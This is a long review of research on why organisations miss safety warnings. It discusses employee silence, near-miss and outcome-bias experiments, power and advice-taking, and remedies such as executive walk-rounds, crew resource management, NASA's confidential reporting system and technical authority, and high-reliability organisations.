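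After the Texas City explosion, the independent Baker Panel reviewed BP's five American refineries and surveyed about 7,500 people there. In its 2007 report, the panel found that managers generally viewed safety more favourably than operators and maintenance workers did. It concluded that Texas City, Toledo and Whiting lacked open, trusting communication between managers and workers, whereas Cherry Point had it. Toledo and Whiting therefore shared this weakness with Texas City without having had such a disaster. The explosion may have made workers at every site more critical in the survey.

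Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from several industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Of these, 85% said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common fear was being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. The concerns went well beyond safety, and many were about the competence of a colleague or manager.

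The 85% figure shows that silence is widespread, but it doesn't measure how often it happens. An employee who has a 95% chance of raising any given concern still has an 87% chance of keeping quiet at least once over 40 concerns. Because the figure comes from only 40 interviews, the true share could be anywhere from about 70% to 93%.

### The claim that executives know 4% of problems

Management writers often cite a much more dramatic claim, the "iceberg of ignorance", which they credit to a Japanese consultant, Sidney Yoshida, in 1989. Form Follows Function's *The Ignorance of Management* repeats the claim that top management knows 4% of an organisation's frontline problems, middle management 9%, supervisors 74% and employees 100%.

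The retellings give different origins for the numbers. A Lean Journey, a management blog, describes a study that Yoshida presented at a quality symposium in Mexico City. Leading for Change's *Spotting the Iceberg of Ignorance* links the figures to Yoshida's work with Calsonic, which made car parts, while Advisorpedia's *Why Leaders Miss What Employees Know* refers to research at a Japanese car manufacturer. All three could describe the same work, but the numbers don't seem to come from a published study with a sample and a method. The writer at Leading for Change admits not knowing whether they are accurate, but calls them representative.

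A similar image was in use at Boeing soon afterwards. *Going to the Gemba* (Welliver, 1992) presents an "Iceberg of Knowledge", in which knowledge of problems lies mostly at the bottom of a company and power at the top. Welliver calls it a descriptive model and cites no survey. His evidence is an episode from 1989, when Boeing's engineers flatly rejected a contract executives expected them to accept. Senior managers then went and talked to engineers "by the thousands". Welliver thought that layers of management too often filtered facts instead of passing them on. More than thirty years later, the FAA's expert panel found a "disconnect" at the same company.

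It is hard to see how anyone could have measured the 4%, because a researcher would need a complete list of a company's problems, including any that nobody had noticed, and would have to ask people at each rank which ones they knew about. The 100% for employees looks like an assumption, since it is true by definition if a problem counts only when an employee mentions it. The 4% also gives a broken locker the same weight as a failing pressure gauge, so an executive who knew only 4% of problems might be very well informed if those were the most serious ones. The claim is best treated as a slogan. The hospital surveys are much better evidence that a gap exists, though they suggest a smaller one.

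### Why better teams can report more errors

Executives who cannot see the work often judge safety by the number of incidents that staff report. The American researcher Amy Edmondson found this measure unreliable in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), a study of eight hospital units. She expected the better-led teams to make fewer medication errors. Recorded error rates differed roughly tenfold between units, but they were higher in the units with better leadership and working relationships.

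Edmondson suspected that good teams were more willing to admit errors, not more likely to make them. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor her hypothesis, observed the units and interviewed staff. He found that some units discussed mistakes openly and others hid them for fear of punishment, and his ranking of the units by openness closely matched their recorded error rates. Eight units are too few to show how general the effect is, and nobody knew the true number of errors in each. Still, his findings make her explanation much more plausible than the idea that good leadership causes mistakes.

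Counts of reported errors can be misleading. Suppose staff on one ward make 20 errors in a month and report 80% of them, while staff on another make 40 and report 10%. The hospital's executives see 16 errors on the first ward and four on the second. If they praise the second ward and send inspectors to the first, staff on the first will learn to report less, and next month's figures will look better without either ward having become safer.

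Staff worry about being punished. In a 2011 article that Bennett and Snyder quote, Edmondson writes that executives usually consider only 2% to 5% of their organisation's failures blameworthy, but say that the organisation treats 70% to 90% as if they were. Managers closer to the wards know that reports are incomplete. *Perceived patient safety culture and its associated factors among clinical managers* surveyed 539 managers in four Chinese hospitals. Only 47.4% of answers about how often staff reported events were positive, and only 40.5% of answers about whether the hospital avoided punishing errors.

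A low count of reported problems can mean that a workplace is safe or that people are not reporting. Executives can check by comparing it with a record that does not depend on anyone's willingness to speak. If an airline's pilots report few unstable approaches but its flight recorders show many, the pilots are under-reporting. If the recorders also show few, the low count is evidence of safe flying.

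### Perceived danger and actual danger

Frontline workers' opinions about what is dangerous can be wrong, but there is some evidence that they are more informative than their managers' opinions. *Relationship of safety climate and safety performance in hospitals* compared survey answers from 91 American hospitals with indicators of possible harm to patients, such as avoidable complications. Hospitals whose frontline staff rated the safety climate more highly had fewer of these events. Senior managers' ratings did not predict them.

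That result fits executive distance well, but it may instead reflect the small number of senior managers in a hospital, which makes their average rating less precise and a real link harder to detect. The study also does not show that a better climate prevents harm, because well-funded hospitals might have both happier staff and fewer complications. *Enhancing hospital safety*, a more recent study, found a strong link between safety climate and safety performance but called for further research to establish that one causes the other.

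Frequent departures from procedure are an equally poor guide to danger. Helmreich and colleagues published audit figures for three airlines. Crews at Airline A made 0.86 errors per flight, of which 18% had consequences, while crews at Airline C made 2.5, of which 7% did. That is about 0.15 consequential errors per flight at A and 0.18 at C, although C's crews made almost three times as many errors. C's crews also faced far fewer threats, so their errors may have had few consequences only because their flights were easy. Airline B had the most consequential errors, 0.48 per flight, though its crews made fewer errors overall (1.9 per flight) than C's.

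Skipping the control check before takeoff can be dangerous even if pilots have done it thousands of times without harm. The check is useful only when something has jammed the controls, which is rare. NBAA's data include 2,923 flights without any check, and its report mentions no accident among them. If there was none, the earlier rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the risk at about one in 1,000 per flight. That limit is far too high to be reassuring in aviation, so the data cannot show that skipping the check is safe.

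A direct comparison of accident rates could not easily show that failing to complete the check is dangerous, either. Suppose that crews who complete it have one accident per million flights and crews who don't have two. A sample the size of NBAA's would then be expected to contain about 0.17 accidents. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need some 70 million flights, with a record of the check before each.

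## Controlled experiments on near misses, power and speaking up

Comparing accident rates might take 70 million flights, but researchers can study decisions with a few hundred people. They show everyone the same hazard, change one detail for a randomly chosen half, and compare the two groups' choices. Random assignment makes these experiments the most direct evidence of cause in this area of research, although each covers only one step, such as how people react to a near miss or whether a trainee contradicts a consultant.

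### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias would help standards slip, because a risky decision that happened to turn out well would look like a good one. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, first tested for it by asking 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life, but it killed 8% of patients. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in outcome, success raised the rating by 0.70 points.

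The students had the same information as the doctor, so the result gave them no reason to change their opinion of the decision. The researchers asked eight of them afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they too had rated the successful decisions more highly.

Some students may still have imagined extra facts, such as a careless doctor. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey asked 40 people to rate bets on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

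Outcomes are sometimes useful evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey point out that people who draw cards from an unknown deck learn something about it, but they learn nothing from an ordinary deck if they replace each card. A board that cannot see what its engineers knew may be right to treat a bad result as a sign of a bad decision. Judging the decision this way is a bias only if the board already has all the relevant information.

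Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The outcome shifted ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. At the lower figure, a typical person who read about a success rated the decision higher than about 78% of those who read about a failure did. The effect in the original 1988 study was smaller (0.21 to 0.53), perhaps because its students saw every version and many remembered their earlier ratings. In the 2023 study, people who said that outcomes should not count still showed a bias of 0.64 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error (0.21 to 1.08). An online atlas of replications, in FORRT's entry *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, lists this as the only repeat of the 1988 study and classes it as successful.

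The outcome also affected whether participants thought most people would have chosen the operation. Judging what most people would choose is close to judging what is normal, so an outcome may change people's idea of normal practice as well as their opinion of one decision.

### How a lucky escape changes the next choice

A near miss gives people more to learn from than a plain success, because something visibly went wrong. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission that succeeded, nearly failed or failed. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both significantly differently from the manager whose mission failed.

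*How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 Harvard Business Review article by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, gives more detail. The fictional manager, short of time, had skipped a peer review and had not investigated a possible design flaw. In the near-miss version, the flaw caused a fault after launch, and the mission survived only because the spacecraft happened to be well aligned with the sun. Even NASA staff, despite the Challenger and Columbia disasters, gave the manager credit for this luck.

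In a second set of experiments, participants played the operator of a Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on in bad weather. The Dillon and Tinsley supplement shows that everyone read the same failure data, but only one group also read about earlier near misses. According to the 2011 article, a severe storm carried a 40% chance of catastrophic wheel failure. About three-quarters of those who knew the rover had survived earlier storms drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

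Both groups knew the 40% figure, but the near-miss group was more comfortable with it. Dillon and Tinsley therefore distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they calculate. A company could have the correct number in its risk register and still take more chances after each near miss.

The rover experiment is harder to interpret than the roulette bets. Participants who heard about several safe crossings had some reason to doubt the 40% estimate, so part of their extra boldness may have been sound reasoning. It would clearly be an error only if they fully accepted the estimate, and they could have agreed that the briefing gave that figure without quite believing it.

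### When a near miss makes people more careful

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. People who saw it as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the later danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

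This reversal matters for the theory of normalisation because many near misses fit both descriptions. After the cold shuttle flight of January 1985, an engineer could truthfully have written either that the second O-ring had held or that hot gas had reached this last seal. The experiments suggest that readers of the second version would have been more cautious about the next flight. They do not explain why an organisation settles on one description. Vaughan traced that part of the process through NASA's files.

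The evidence on how people perceive near misses is mixed. An article from AIHA, an American association for workplace health specialists, calls the research "unequivocal" and says that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. However, *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) tested the effect with real money and found either no change or more caution.

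The 160 participants faced a wheel with 18 fields, one of which cost an uninsured player about €14, a substantial loss compared with average session earnings of about €20. A spin that stopped on a field next to the losing one counted as a near-loss. Some participants privately stated what insurance was worth to them, others did the same but then saw other people's figures, and the rest traded insurance in a market.

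Near-losses did not significantly change the values stated in the first two groups. Buyers in the market became more careful, offering about 12% more for insurance after a near-loss. The private group had only 16 buyers, and its results are compatible with near-losses reducing what they would pay by about a sixth, so the experiment cannot rule out a modest version of the effect Dillon and Tinsley found.

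Heinrich and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the earlier studies' use of hypothetical scenarios. This is not entirely fair, because the supplement to the rover study includes a screen explaining payoffs to students. A better explanation may be that the wheel resembles Baron and Hershey's ordinary deck of cards. Players could see all 18 fields, so they could learn nothing about the odds from a near-loss. Engineers rarely know the odds of a new failure, so a lucky escape can reassure them more easily. Not knowing the odds also makes it harder to prove that they were wrong to feel reassured.

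Evidence from real hazards is mixed too. Heinrich and colleagues cite a survey from the 1970s suggesting that people who had escaped flood damage by luck were more likely to let their insurance lapse. But in an article on PreventionWeb, Dillon describes a study of South Carolina residents who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. The false alarm played only a minor role in whether they evacuated for the next storm, Hurricane Fran.

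Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, attributes risky choices after a near miss to neglect of base rates, which are how often such events end badly overall. Four studies tested whether people neglect base rates more when they think about a case concretely than when they think about it abstractly. If they do, the engineers closest to a damaged part may be the most easily reassured when it survives, and an executive who sees only failure rates may be less reassured. Distance would then partly protect executives against normalisation, even though it also keeps warnings from reaching them.

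### Power and the weight people give to advice

A warning can reach an executive and still have little effect. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) tested whether feeling powerful makes people ignore advice. It measured advice-taking by how far people moved from their first answer towards an adviser's. Someone who guesses $20,000, hears $30,000 and settles on $22,500 has moved a quarter of the way, so the advice has a weight of 0.25.

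In the larger of two experiments, 254 adults guessed the value of the coins in three jars. The researchers then randomly assigned them to write for two minutes about a time when they had power, a time when they lacked it, or their recent meals. They then saw another person's guesses, which were in fact the correct answers rounded to the nearest dollar, and could revise their own. In the second experiment, 126 students estimated tuition fees at seven universities after a similar writing task, and the advice they saw was real and varied in quality.

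| Experiment | Group | Weight on advice | Confidence in first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, 254 adults | Low power | 0.28 | 3.90 |
| Coins, 254 adults | Wrote about meals | 0.26 | 3.96 |
| Coins, 254 adults | High power | 0.19 | 4.32 |
| Tuition fees, 126 students | Low power | 0.25 | 3.18 |
| Tuition fees, 126 students | High power | 0.19 | 3.78 |

The high-power groups were more confident, although their first answers were no more accurate. Statistical tests suggested that this extra confidence partly explained their resistance to advice.

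Power made less difference than people's general reluctance to change their minds. Suppose an executive thinks a launch has a 1% chance of disaster and an engineer says 10%. With the weights from the coin experiment, an executive who felt powerful would move to 2.7%, and one who felt powerless to about 3.5%. Both figures are well below the 5.5% they would reach by giving the two opinions equal weight.

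The claim that power makes people less accurate has weaker support. In the tuition experiment, the high-power group's final answers were wrong by an average of $10,015 and the low-power group's by $8,748, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The experiment also used only a few minutes of writing to produce the feeling of power. Other researchers have failed to reproduce many findings from brief tasks like this, so these results need independent replication.

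See and colleagues also surveyed 208 people about to start business school, most of them still working full-time, and asked their co-workers how well they took advice. The simple correlation between power and advice-taking was −0.09, too weak to distinguish from zero. It became slightly stronger and statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for gender, time spent working together and whether co-workers considered the person a good leader. People seen as good leaders took much more advice, so the workplace evidence gives little reason to think that powerful people inevitably stop listening.

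### Contradicting a superior who is wrong

Researchers have used medical simulations to test whether trainees object to a senior's wrong decisions. In *Power and conflict* (2015), Friedman, Hayter, Everett and their colleagues put 34 trainee anaesthetists through a simulated emergency in which a patient's airway was failing. An actor playing the consultant made clearly wrong decisions, giving each trainee four chances to object. The researchers randomly assigned trainees to a consultant who was either strict and dismissive or open and inclusive.

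The researchers scored each trainee's best challenge on a scale from silence to a decisive intervention. The median score was 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the open one, and the highest score in either group was 6. The lowest quarter of trainees scored 2.2 or below with the strict consultant and 3.0 or below with the open one. The researchers did not report what share of trainees challenged effectively. The difference between groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), and with only 34 trainees the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers were more struck by how poorly trainees in both groups challenged the consultant.

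The consultant anaesthetist's gender made a clearer difference in a similar simulation with 29 respiratory therapists. Their median total score for challenges was 11 when the consultant was a woman and 4 when the consultant was a man. The rank was the same in both cases, so status seems to depend on more than job title.

Junior staff sometimes challenge their seniors' errors. In *Speak up! Barriers to challenging erroneous decisions of seniors in anaesthesia*, trainees with one or two years of experience effectively challenged a scripted error, and those with two years did so faster. In discussion groups, more senior trainees described barriers to speaking up, including worries about relationships and negative consequences. Training may also explain some of the variation between studies, since Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017), in *Challenging authority during an emergency*, found that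 residents performed better after training in how to challenge a supervisor.

None of these simulations directly tests the effect of rank. Friedman and colleagues varied the consultant's manner, and the therapists' study varied gender, but every participant faced a senior person. To isolate rank, researchers would need to have a consultant give the wrong order to one group and a fellow trainee give the same order to another. Trainees might be slow to correct anyone in an emergency, in which case hierarchy would explain less of their silence than it seems to.

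### The steps that experiments have not tested

The near-miss experiments measure how individuals judge a lucky escape. In Vaughan's account, the person making that judgement also signs a document, and the next reviewer treats the decision as a precedent. Participants in the experiments inherited no earlier decision and did not have to defend their own to a successor. A group might worsen or correct individual overconfidence. In the insurance market, people who could see one another's bids became more careful after a near-loss, although traders with money at stake have different incentives from engineers on the same project.

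The experiments also don't show whether the effect accumulates or fades, because participants make only one decision about a rover. A second near miss might reassure people further, or it might convince them that their luck is running out. A small effect could become dangerous over several years if people accept a little more risk each time, but it could be harmless if it wears off within a week.

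Production pressure is weak or missing in most of these studies. A student who stops the rover does not delay a customer's launch or lose a bonus, and a trainee who contradicts an actor does not have to work for that person the next day. Under real pressure, people might therefore be more readily reassured by near misses and more likely to stay silent. But people facing a real explosion may also think harder than people facing an imaginary one.

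The simulations study whether a trainee speaks up, while See's experiments study how people respond to advice they have received. Neither includes a middle manager who summarises the warning before it reaches an executive. The adviser in See's experiments was another participant or another student, with no special expertise. An executive might give more weight to a specialist's advice, or less to a subordinate's.

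Field records can fill some of these gaps. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, Madsen found that NASA recorded near misses better, and used them more to improve its operations, when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of its projects. Columbia launched when few near misses were being reported. The findings suggest that an organisation can influence whether its staff recognise a near miss as a warning, but leaders may also have changed budgets, staff or reporting rules when they emphasised safety, which could also explain the difference.

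Researchers could use a simulated plant to test how a precedent spreads, since it would be unethical to let a real refinery's standards slip to see whether it explodes. They could ask small groups to run the plant for several weeks, replace one member at a time, and arrange lucky escapes for half of the groups. If those groups accepted more risk than the others, and continued to do so after every original member had left, the experiment would show an organisation normalising a danger.

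## Tests of remedies in high-risk industries

Researchers can also test a supposed cause by removing it and seeing whether safety improves. If executive distance causes oversight failures, executives who spend time with frontline staff should learn of dangers sooner. If rank keeps people silent, training them to speak up should prevent some accidents. Hospitals, airlines and NASA have tried these remedies and several others, but researchers have tested few of them well.

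### Executives on the wards

Many hospitals send executives to the wards to ask staff about safety problems. The early evidence for this practice came mostly from hospitals that chose to adopt it and kept it up. Of seven hospitals that adopted one such programme, only two continued for three years. Those two reported that staff views of safety had improved, but nobody reported results for the other five.

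Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, avoided that problem by randomly picking 24 hospitals from a sample of 92 in America to run an 18-month programme from January 2005. Four senior managers, such as the chief executive and the head of nursing, each spent between 30 minutes and two hours watching work in the same area, for example an emergency department. They also held an open meeting there about safety. Managers and staff then listed the problems, decided what to do about them and were supposed to report back. Each round took about three months.

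Hospitals would not share their accident records, so the researchers asked nurses to rate from 1 to 5 whether safety and quality were improving. In the 56 areas with the programme, the average rating fell from 3.78 to 3.69, while in 138 similar areas elsewhere it stayed at 3.8. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, the researchers estimated that the programme lowered the rating by 0.17 points. Given the margin of error, the drop could be anywhere from almost nothing to a third of a point, so the harm may have been trivial, but a substantial average benefit is very unlikely.

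The managers visited a typical area three or four times and uncovered 19 problems, and the hospital acted on 11 of them. Results were better where a senior manager was responsible for getting problems fixed, and where more of the solved problems were easy ones. In one improving unit, the medication room was too small for two nurses to prepare drugs at the same time, and managers agreed with staff to move it. In an emergency department whose score fell from 4.4 to 3.0, a manager spent a 30-minute meeting having staff rate their problems by importance, and the hospital solved none of them.

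These conditions are less certain than the average result because hospitals chose for themselves how to handle the problems. The finding about easy problems comes from only 24 areas, and the paper overstates its size. According to the paper's tables, a typical difference in the share of easy problems is associated with about a quarter of a point, not the full point the paper reports. Solving the most serious problem seemed to make no difference, but only about three of the 24 areas had left theirs unsolved, too few for a useful comparison. On average, no more than six nurses answered in each area, so some of the largest rises and falls may be due to chance.

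Asking about problems without fixing them can plausibly make matters worse. Nurses can assume that executives don't know about a broken alarm, but if it is still broken after a visit, they know that somebody was told and did nothing. Tucker, in Harvard School of Public Health's *‘Management by Walking Around’ programs in hospitals* (2014), blames expectations that the visits raised and managers then failed to meet. Staff who conclude that speaking up is pointless will probably say less next time. An unrepaired fault may also come to seem accepted, much as faults with signed waivers did at NASA, because senior people have seen it and work has continued.

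A more favourable explanation is that the visits made nurses notice more faults, so their opinion fell even though the wards were no more dangerous. The safety officer at one hospital said that the programme "heighten[s] the awareness among people". The researchers later found no significant relationship in public data on clinical outcomes, so both explanations remain possible.

An earlier randomised trial found no average effect. In *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes*, Thomas, Sexton and colleagues (2005) assigned 23 units of a Houston hospital to receive monthly executive visits for three months or none. Nurses' safety climate scores afterwards averaged 78.3 out of 100 in the visited units and 77.9 in the others. The paper emphasises a more favourable comparison between nurses in visited units who had attended a session, who scored 81.0, and nurses in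 the other units who had not, who scored 74.9. But executives visited only during the day, so this partly compares day shifts with night shifts. The comparison also excludes nurses in the unvisited units who had attended a session elsewhere or weren't sure whether they had. The published averages imply that these nurses scored about 82, so it is unclear whether attending a session in a visited unit raised scores.

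Other research is more positive but weaker. *A checklist for patient safety rounds at the care pathway level* cites a review of eight studies. All eight reported some improvement in safety culture or staff opinion, but none showed less risk or harm to patients. *Association between culture of patient safety and burnout in pediatric hospitals* describes a study of 31 American hospitals that linked visits followed by feedback to a better safety culture. This fits the idea that follow-up matters, although well-run hospitals may simply be better at giving feedback.

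Visits can work well for other purposes, such as raising sales. *Motivating through Managing by Walking Around* (Martinez-Jerez, Casas-Arce and Moran, 2019) reports that sales productivity rose by 10% when managers at a Latin American bank visited branches. Sales staff can respond to encouragement by selling harder, but a nurse with a broken bed needs somebody to pay for a new one.

### Training crews to challenge the captain

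On 27 March 1977 a KLM captain began his takeoff at Tenerife while another jumbo jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other jet was clear, the captain insisted that it was, and 583 people died in the collision. The following year a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, dealing with a landing-gear fault until the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The junior crew had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough to make the captain land.

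After NASA held a workshop on such accidents in 1979, airlines developed what is now called crew resource management. The training teaches captains to invite disagreement and junior crew to state a concern clearly, then repeat it more firmly if nobody responds. It began with pilots and later included cabin crew and others. *The evolution of Crew Resource Management training in commercial aviation* (1999) describes a later version focused on catching errors before they do harm, and warns that the training works better in some national cultures than in others.

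There is fairly good evidence that crew resource management training changes people. O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Crew resource management training effectiveness*, combined 16 evaluations and found that trained crews improved in attitudes and behaviour. Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie found that medical residents were also better at challenging a supervisor after similar training. But the 16 evaluations measured participants' opinions of the course, attitudes, knowledge and behaviour, and a crew can improve on all of these without having fewer accidents.

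O'Connor, Jones and colleagues (2012) studied crew resource management training among US naval aviators, 172 of whom completed a knowledge test and 553 an attitude survey. The aviators thought the training useful, generally knew its content and agreed with it. But the study found no good evidence that the training was reducing the rate of accidents involving failures of crew coordination between 1997 and 2007. An earlier review, *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), had also concluded that the training's true impact was still unknown, in aviation and elsewhere.

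That does not show that the training fails. To have a good chance of detecting a halving of the accident rate, researchers would need roughly 46 accidents before the training and 23 after it, and few airlines have had nearly that many. Regulators now require the training, so researchers have no untrained airlines to compare with trained ones. Cockpit warning systems and simulators also improved over the same decades, and could account for much of the fall in accidents that people sometimes credit to better teamwork.

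The training also addresses differences in status more than normalisation. It helps a co-pilot who is worried but afraid to say so. It would have helped the Bedford crew less, because they skipped their control checks so routinely that neither pilot may have had a concern to raise.

### Reporting in confidence

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew nearly hit high ground on the approach to Dulles airport, outside Washington. They told their company, but there was no mechanism for sharing the warning with other airlines (NASA, 2021). Six weeks later, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain on the same approach, killing all 92 people aboard.

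The FAA began a national reporting programme in 1975, but decided that pilots would be more open with an agency that could not punish them. It therefore pays NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how a report passes through it:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else in aviation sends NASA a form. The person's name and contact details are on a detachable strip.
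2. Two analysts, themselves experienced aviation staff, read the report within five working days. If the hazard is urgent, they send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify the details.
4. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy.
5. Analysts remove anything else that could identify people, add selected reports to a public database, and destroy the originals.

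Immunity is limited under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). A pilot who broke a rule may still receive a formal finding of violation, but not a fine or a suspended licence. To qualify, the pilot must have filed a report within ten days, must not have broken the rule deliberately, and must have had no violation in the previous five years. Immunity does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached.

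Intentional departures from procedure are common, as the cockpit audits showed, but under the rule on deliberate violations a pilot who reports one has no promise of immunity. Pilots may also not think to report a shortcut that everyone takes. The system is therefore better at finding confusing charts and honest mistakes than at finding normalised habits.

By the end of 2023 the Aviation Safety Reporting System had received 2,068,784 reports, and monthly intake had risen from about 400 in the early days to 8,841. This growth doesn't show whether flying became safer or more dangerous, because people may have become more willing to report, as in Edmondson's hospital units. The number of reports also depends on the amount of flying, and it fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The FAA advises against using the reports to measure trends, because many events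 go unreported and nobody verifies most accounts. Even experienced witnesses can be inaccurate, as when senior pilots misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence.

A better measure would be the number of hazards fixed. NASA had issued 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, and some led to clear improvements. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted cross and move it so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. However, the system issued about one alert for every 190 reports up to 2013, and one for every 600 in the following decade. Duplicate reports may explain part of the change, since several people can report the same event and airlines can now forward their internal reports. NASA also has no power to correct hazards, so the system depends on others to correct them, which the weaker hospitals in Tucker and Singer's trial failed to do.

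No country has tested a system for sharing safety warnings among airlines by introducing it at a random half of its airports, and without that kind of comparison its effect on accidents is unknown. The system does avoid a demonstrable obstacle, because a warning that would once have stopped at one airline's head office can now reach every airline without passing through a chain of managers.

### Checkers with their own authority

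After the loss of the shuttle Columbia, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended that the managers who had to meet the schedule should no longer control technical safety requirements or waivers to them. NASA responded by naming engineers as "technical warrant holders", each with authority over the safety requirements for a system, such as the shuttle's propulsion, or for an engineering discipline. Headquarters funded their work, and they did not report to the programme manager. On matters of human safety, they had the same authority as the manager, and disagreements between them went to headquarters.

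A task group reviewing NASA's preparations to fly again judged that the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations, according to its report on SpaceRef. Soon afterwards, in early 2006, a new administrator began moving the authority from the warrant holders into the existing engineering departments, and dropped "independent" from its name. Engineers could still reach top management without going through the programme manager. But some of those exercising the authority now also did the projects' technical work, so they knew the hardware better and were also more likely to share the assumptions of the people they were checking.

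NASA's separate technical authority was still in place when the agency decided to put astronauts on Boeing's Starliner. Michigan Public reports that more than 30 launch attempts had produced "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", and that investigators described leaders as "overly risk-tolerant". NASASpaceflight (2026) adds that NASA let the propulsion system operate outside the limits for which engineers had qualified it. The technical authority did not prevent this. NASA later refused to bring the crew home in the capsule, but it had another spacecraft available, so the case doesn't show how much the technical authority contributed to that decision.

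NASA then came under budget pressure, and in July 2025 employees signed a formal dissent, Stand Up for Science's *The NASA Voyager Declaration*, which opposed any change to the technical authority made for reasons other than safety. One employee told CNN that the system gave staff another way to raise a serious disagreement, and called the expected changes "a really scary prospect". NASA's press secretary replied that any staff reductions would protect safety-critical roles, Chang (2025) reported in *Hundreds of NASA Employees, Past and Present, Sign Letter of Formal Dissent*. The design has a weakness, because NASA decides how many people work for the technical authority that is meant to restrain it. However, the employees' fear is not evidence that the cuts weakened the system.

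Some overseers sit further outside the organisations they review. The National Transportation Safety Board has been separate from the Department of Transportation since 1975, so it can criticise the FAA without criticising its own parent department. It can recommend changes but cannot order them, and its Bedford report had little immediate effect on other pilots. NASA's outside safety panel can also only advise. *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026) reports that in October the panel was about to recommend that NASA re-examine its plans for the Artemis IV Moon landing. Outside bodies also face budget pressure. The White House proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board in its budgets for 2018 and 2026.

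Stop-work authority gives every worker the right to halt a job that looks unsafe, without first passing a warning up to management. It is common in oil and gas, and announcing it costs a company almost nothing. But a worker who uses it must challenge superiors in public, at some expense to the employer. In Friedman and colleagues' simulation, most of the trainee anaesthetists did poorly at challenging a superior.

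Stop-work authority also depends on workers believing that something is wrong. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had this authority on 20 April 2010, when a pressure test on their well gave abnormal readings. They settled on a harmless explanation and carried on, and the blowout that evening killed 11 people. A company can count how often workers stop a job, but a low count is ambiguous in the same way as a low count of reported errors. There seems to be no controlled study of whether stop-work authority reduces accidents.

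### Organisations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied how people worked in organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few disasters. They chose US Navy aircraft carriers, the FAA's air traffic control system and a Californian nuclear power plant, and called them high-reliability organisations.

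The researchers saw an aircraft carrier's steep formal hierarchy loosen during landings, when decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even the most junior sailor on deck could suspend landings without asking, and had a duty to do so on seeing a danger. Officers might review the decision afterwards, but they did not punish a sailor for being wrong. Sailors had daily practice with this stop-work authority, which refinery workers do not get from a poster announcing it.

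When an air traffic controller's screen was filling up, colleagues gathered behind and watched for conflicts the controller might miss. Staff at the nuclear plant constantly questioned and revised their written procedures. All three organisations trained heavily, and had people or equipment in reserve to catch an error. If these practices explain their safety records, then contrary to Perrow's theory, good organisation can make even complex, tightly coupled systems very safe.

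The political scientist Scott Sagan challenged that conclusion in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons. In the archives, he found a series of near misses. The nuclear forces had looked like an ideal case for the Berkeley theory because they had strict discipline, constant training and many backup systems, and there had never been an accidental nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, later found to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned this alarm into the order to launch nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

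A backup system had helped to cause that near miss, because the alarms were linked so that one base could warn others. Sagan also argued that the military often learned little from such events, since officers had careers to protect and secrecy kept outsiders from asking questions. The Berkeley researchers replied that they had never claimed such organisations were free of failure, and that they had been describing how the organisations worked, not prescribing a method for others to follow.

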